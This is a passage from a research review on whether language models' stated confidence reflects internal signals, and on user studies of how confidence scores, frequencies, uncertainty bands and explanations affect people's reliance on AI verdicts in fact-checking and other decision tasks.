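The fact-checker can test the reason by asking again several times with the trial that found no effect removed, and then with it replaced by a trial of similar length that agrees with the first. If the answers become steadier only when the trials agree, the conflict probably caused the variation. The case is stronger if the answers also become steadier when she instead replaces the first trial with another that found no effect, because agreement then matters whether the trials found an effect or not.

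### A forecast or a self-report

A language model's stated confidence could be calibrated without reflecting its internal state, just as a temperature estimate can be calibrated by using the average for the date, without measuring the air. This would be the case if models learn calibrated confidence as a separate skill. Yona and colleagues warn that a model could learn to hedge whenever a question mentions something rare, without drawing on its own state. Its confidence might still be a useful forecast of whether its answer is correct.

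Developers can train a model to express its uncertainty better, but success wouldn't show whether the model had learned to consult an internal signal or to recognise difficult questions. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes how developers train models on chosen confidence levels or reward them for reliable estimates. A model that almost always states the same level produces few other reports to reward, so the paper proposes first training it to use a wider range. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) instead trains a model on answers whose hedges match how much its own responses vary.

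The swapping experiment is better than any calibration score at distinguishing confidence that reflects an internal signal from confidence that depends only on the question. If stated confidence depended only on the question, changing the activations while leaving the text alone should not affect it. The change instead moved stated confidence in the direction of the transplanted case. For the models that Kumaran and colleagues studied, the evidence therefore favours the view that stated confidence reflects an internal signal. Miao and Ungar's results suggest that models can report a sound signal poorly, and those of Zhao and colleagues suggest that particular components can inflate the stated confidence.

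The experiments show that the rating depends on the stored signal, but they don't show what the signal depends on. It may be a learned forecast based on features such as how rare a name is. The best evidence is also limited to open models with at most 27 billion parameters, mostly giving short answers. For GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the evidence from hedging phrases concerns only their behaviour.

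If the signal is an evaluation of the finished answer, then by stating "80%" the model reports that evaluation, not how it arrived at "yes". The fact-checker can compare the figure with the model's past accuracy to decide how far to rely on it. To find out what made the model unsure about green tea, she still has to change the evidence and see how its confidence changes.

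## Whether people decide better with confidence reports and explanations of uncertainty

A fact-checker who reads "Yes, 80%" must decide whether to publish the answer or look further. Researchers who study such decisions look for *appropriate reliance*, which means following a system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Overreliance means following a wrong answer, and underreliance means rejecting a right one.

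The number of correct decisions is a poor measure of appropriate reliance. Suppose a system labels 100 claims true or false and gets 80 right.

| Fact-checker | Right verdicts followed | Wrong verdicts followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every verdict | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 80 |
| Follows selectively | 72 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 86 |
| Is suspicious of the system | 50 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 68 |

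The first fact-checker makes more correct decisions than the third but doesn't distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones at all. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, found this problem in Lai and Tan's earlier study of deception detection. The AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%, so anything that made people follow the AI more often would raise their accuracy. The displays Lai and Tan tested raised accuracy but also made people more willing to accept the AI's wrong answers.

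### Confidence scores and decisions

Zhang and colleagues chose a task that people and the AI did about equally well. They asked 72 online workers to predict from eight facts, such as age and occupation, whether a person earned more than $50,000. Participants gained five cents for a correct answer and lost two for a wrong one. Half of them saw how many times out of ten the model was correct about similar people. The researchers checked that these figures were calibrated.

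The confidence scores helped people trust the model more when it was more likely to be right, even when they had to hand over the decision without seeing its prediction. But the scores did not make the final decisions more accurate. In a second experiment, explanations of how each fact had influenced the prediction did not noticeably affect whether people trusted the model in the right cases.

Trust in a model can improve without leading to better decisions. Suppose a calibrated model reports 90% confidence about 60 people and 60% confidence about another 40. It is right about 54 people in the first group and 24 in the second, or 78 in all. A user who decides the 40 doubtful cases herself raises that total only if she gets more than 24 right. If she finds the same cases hard and also gets 24 right, the total stays at 78, but if she has information the model lacks and gets 30 right, it rises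 to 84. Zhang and colleagues likewise suggest that the benefit depends on whether people have knowledge that makes up for the AI's errors.

Papantonis and Belle (2025), in *Why not both?*, report a more favourable result. They report 120 participants in the abstract but 112 in the methods section. For each of 16 people, participants judged whether the person earned more than $100,000, saw the model's advice and then answered again. One group saw only the model's prediction, a second also saw its confidence, a third also saw how well the model identified each salary class, and a fourth saw all of this and feature attributions for the prediction.

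Participants' final answers were significantly more accurate than the model's, which were 75% accurate, in every group except the one that saw only predictions. Papantonis and Belle conclude that uncertainty estimates were enough to improve accuracy. But only the two groups with the least information improved significantly on their own first answers, and the group that saw only predictions improved most. The other two groups' first answers were more accurate, which left less room to improve. The study therefore doesn't show that adding a confidence score improved decisions more than the prediction alone did.

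Participants' accuracy improved mostly when they were unsure and the model was confident. When both they and the model were confident, accuracy fell slightly, and the drop was significant only in the group with explanations. Papantonis and Belle suspect that explanations combined with high confidence led to some overreliance.

The explanations helped people understand the model. In a final test, 64% of the group with explanations could name the feature that mattered most in a particular case, and nobody in the other three groups could. The group with explanations was also better at predicting the model's answers and at judging which changes would alter them, but no better at recognising when a prediction was wrong.

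Explanations can make wrong predictions more persuasive. In *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions* (2023), Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues had 659 people identify handwritten digits and 665 classify reviews as positive or negative. In both tasks, inductive-style explanations led people to follow the AI even when it was wrong, though people still relied mainly on the digit or review itself.

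### Explaining the confidence score

Le, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals*, tested explanations of a model's confidence, whereas the studies above tested explanations of its predictions. In one example, the model predicts with 57.8% confidence that a service worker earns less than $50,000. The explanation shows that the confidence would have been 30.1% if the same person had been a manager. Like counterfactual CLUE, the method searches for a small change to the case, but it requires the prediction to stay the same.

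Le (2023) reports two experiments with 180 participants in total in *Explaining the Uncertainty in AI-Assisted Decision Making*. One used income data, and the other used data on employees who might leave a company. A control group saw only cases and predictions, while the other groups also saw counterfactuals, either as a table of examples or as a chart. Participants then had to choose the case in which the model would be most confident. Both formats improved their choices and raised their trust in the model.

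The improvement shows that people learned something about what affects the confidence score, but not that they could tell when to follow the model. Greater trust would be harmful if the model were wrong. An earlier version of the paper, *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2022), left the effect on decisions to future studies.

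People using the table looked for the most similar example and overlooked the overall trend, while people using the chart saw the trend but were unwilling to extend it beyond the values shown.

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested how explanations of uncertainty affect people's decisions. The team, which includes the developers of fact-checking CLUE, used that method to explain a language model's certainty about eight claims. The method writes explanations from passages that agree or conflict. The team edited some of the explanations for length, structure and missing information, so the experiment tested improved versions of the method's output.

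The 208 participants saw the AI's verdict and its certainty for each claim, and could open two evidence documents. Seventy also saw explanations of the uncertainty, 69 saw explanations of the verdict, and the other 69 saw only a sentence restating the verdict and certainty. Participants had five minutes per claim to choose between using the AI's verdict, which was wrong half the time, and doing more research.

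| | Explanation of uncertainty | Explanation of verdict | Verdict and certainty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a correct verdict | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| Used a wrong verdict | 32% | 39% | 36% |
| Appropriate choices | 70% | 68% | 69% |
| Rated helpfulness, from 1 to 5 | 3.80 | 3.88 | 3.32 |

The third row, calculated from the first two, counts a choice as appropriate if a participant used a correct verdict or declined a wrong one. This measure is rough, because someone who wants more research on a correct verdict may just be careful. Participants rated both kinds of explanation as significantly more helpful than the restated verdict, but overall reliance did not differ significantly between the groups (*p* = .164). The group with explanations of uncertainty used verdicts least often, whether they were wrong or correct. If that pattern is real, it suggests that these participants were slightly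 more cautious in general, rather than better at recognizing when the AI was wrong.

The experiment was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect, but not to rule out a small one. Access to the evidence documents may also have hidden a benefit of the explanations. Participants said they had used the evidence in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source of information, and only three people never opened a document. In the group without explanations, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. People without an explanation could make up for it by reading the documents. Explanations might matter more in a system that doesn't let users check its sources.

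One of the claims was that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics. The AI wrongly judged it true with 73% certainty. The explanation of uncertainty cited three passages, all as reducing the AI's certainty, including one about a brand that makes plastic-free bags. A careful reader would have had good reason to reject the verdict but would not have learned why the certainty was as high as 73%.

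### What "31% certainty" meant

The certainty scores make the experiment harder to interpret. For the claim that a windmill never produces as much energy as it takes to build, the screen showed "False" and 31%. If 31% were the probability that this true-or-false verdict was correct, "True" would have had a probability of 69%, and the AI should have chosen it.

Warren and colleagues computed uncertainty from the entropy of the model's probabilities for three answers (true, false and not enough information). The most probable of three answers must have a probability of at least 33.3%, so 31% can't be that probability. They don't state how they converted entropy into a percentage. One natural way would be to subtract the entropy's share of its maximum from 100%. If the model gave "false" 72%, "true" 20% and "not enough information" 8%, the entropy would be 1.10 bits out of a possible 1.58, and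 a participant would see a certainty of 31% for a verdict to which the model gave a probability of 72%.

Warren and colleagues told participants that the score showed how confident the system was in its verdict. Participants used verdicts with more than 50% certainty 63% of the time and the others 47% of the time. This preference couldn't help them, because the researchers had chosen the claims so that half of the verdicts were right at either level of certainty. The average score was 57% for the wrong verdicts and 52% for the right ones. The experiment shows that a certainty score influences people, but not whether a calibrated score would help them.

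The scores that Le and colleagues used raise the same question, since a model with two possible answers can't give its preferred one a probability of 30.1%. Le and colleagues mention several measures of confidence, including the margin between the two highest probabilities. On that measure, a score of 57.8% would mean that the model gave its prediction a probability of 78.9% and the alternative 21.1%. A user who took 57.8% for the chance of being right would think the prediction was little better than a coin toss.

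### Percentages, frequencies and bands

People respond to how a system expresses its confidence as well as to how confident it is. *Communicating Uncertainty in Explanations of the Outcomes of Machine Learning Models* (Zukerman and Maruf, 2024) compared two ways of expressing confidence in a prediction of heart disease. One stated that the AI was 90% confident, and the other added that it had been correct for 180 of 200 similar people. One group saw only the first wording, another saw only the second, and a third saw the percentage and then the frequency. The study had 86 valid responses.

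The level of confidence mattered most. On a seven-point scale, a confidence of 90% raised people's willingness to accept the prediction by about half a point. A confidence of 65% lowered it by a quarter of a point in the first two groups combined and by half a point in the third. Wording made no significant difference in the first two groups. When people in the third group compared the two wordings, they chose the frequency as the better aid to decisions 90 times and the plain percentage 10 times. That preference is unsurprising, because the frequency wording included the percentage and always came second.

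The frequency adds useful information. In the group that saw only frequencies, results based on 200 people raised acceptance and results based on 20 lowered it. This is sensible, because a rate of 90% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points with 200 cases and 13 with 20. But each participant saw only four of the eight combinations of outcome, confidence and group size, so other differences between the cases may have contributed. Zukerman and Maruf also measured only acceptance, not whether people accepted the right predictions.

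There is some evidence that expressing a model's uncertainty as a frequency also helps people adjust their reliance on it more appropriately. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Cao and colleagues that found this in skin cancer screening.

A frequency can still mislead if users don't know what it counts. The third group in the experiment by Papantonis and Belle saw the model's recall, the share of people in a salary class that the model correctly identifies. The researchers treat recall as the share of the model's predictions for that class that are correct, but the two shares can differ widely. Suppose 250 of 1,000 people earn more than $100,000, and a model finds 125 of them and wrongly includes 25 others. Its recall is 50%, but 125 of its 150 predictions of a high salary, or 83%, are correct.

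Showing people a model's recall can change their decisions. When participants were unsure and the model confidently predicted a lower salary, those who saw a recall of 91% for that class changed their answer to match the model's in 89% of trials, compared with 60% for those who saw only the confidence score.

Charts can be harder to read than numbers. Rollwagen and colleagues tested a scheduling system with 12 ward managers and four nurses at a hospital. The system forecast how much care patients would need and how many staff would be absent. One version showed each forecast as a line, and another added a shaded band for the range of likely values, which was wider when the forecast was more uncertain.

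With either version, participants reliably identified the days that needed a change of plan, scoring at least 0.94 on a scale where 1 means no missed days and no false alarms. With the band, they scored only 0.38 when asked which days had the least uncertain forecast of care demand, and 0.31 when asked which had the most uncertain forecast of absences. Many looked for where the band was lowest or highest instead of where it was narrowest or widest, even though a note explained how to read it. Of 44 comments about the uncertainty display or the note, 23 were negative, 16 neutral and 5 positive.

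The band also lowered participants' confidence in their decisions from 5.00 to 3.94 on a seven-point scale. Lower confidence would be an improvement if people had been too sure of uncertain forecasts, but these participants often misread the band. The version with the band also included two extra questions about uncertainty, which most people found hard and which may account for part of the drop. The researchers drew the bands by hand to suit the tasks, so the results concern the display and not the quality of the estimates.

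One participant wondered why the system could predict absences exactly on some days but not on others, which is a request for an explanation of the uncertainty. Another asked what to do with the information about uncertainty, and a third suggested planning for spare staff on days when the forecast was very uncertain.

The system could also suggest changes to the schedule, with or without short reasons such as "reduction of overstaffing". Participants mostly liked the reasons but accepted about as many suggestions with them (4.50 out of six on average) as without them (4.44). In eye tracking, they spent a smaller share of their time looking at the schedule when reasons were present. Rollwagen and colleagues suspect that the reasons reassured people instead of prompting them to check. The experiment didn't measure whether the accepted suggestions were good.

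### The gap between the model and the reader

Language models present a further problem because readers can judge a model's confidence from its wording. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) compared models' and readers' confidence in the same answers in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. When readers saw the models' ordinary explanations, their confidence was less well calibrated than the models' and a poorer guide to which answers were right.

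Both gaps narrowed for all three models when the researchers selected explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence, though readers still generally had a larger calibration error than the models. This is good evidence that wording can convey information a model already has. It is weaker evidence about decisions, because the researchers compared how confident readers were, not what they did.

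Better wording also can't convey information that the confidence signal lacks. Yona and colleagues reviewed how well such signals distinguish right answers from wrong ones on realistic factual questions. The chance that a random right answer scored higher than a random wrong one was usually 70% to 85%, where guessing would give 50%. They calculate that a model with a 25% error rate would have to discard more than half of its correct answers to bring the rate down to 5%. A fact-checker who relied on the confidence signal alone would face the same trade-off, however clearly the model expressed its confidence.

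### What user studies can settle

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes three qualities of an explanation: whether people find it understandable, whether it helps them achieve a goal, and whether it is faithful to the model. User studies can measure the first two but can't establish faithfulness, since an explanation might help people for reasons unrelated to the model. For example, the passages about tea bags would help a fact-checker reject the verdict even if they hadn't affected the AI's certainty.

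The results are therefore mainly evidence about design. They give developers of fact-checking systems good reason to put the evidence on the same screen as the verdict, and hospitals good reason to test an uncertainty display on their own staff before using it, whether or not a confidence report is an explanation.

The usefulness of confidence scores and explanations of uncertainty helps decide whether they count as explanations only for people who define an explanation by its effect on users, and those people would have to specify the effect. The experiments by Zhang and colleagues and Warren and colleagues give little support to either if the effect is better decisions. If the effect is a better understanding of the model, feature attributions qualify much more easily than confidence scores. Papantonis and Belle gave some groups only predictions and measures of confidence, and nobody in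 those groups could name the feature that mattered most in a particular case.

In Zukerman and Maruf's study, however, 181 of 228 replies from the two groups that saw a single wording agreed that the uncertainty information would help them understand the AI's reasoning, although a figure such as 90% contains none of that reasoning. If an explanation is whatever users find explanatory, this result could support calling a confidence report an explanation. On Hempel's account, whether users find a report explanatory has no bearing on whether it is an explanation.
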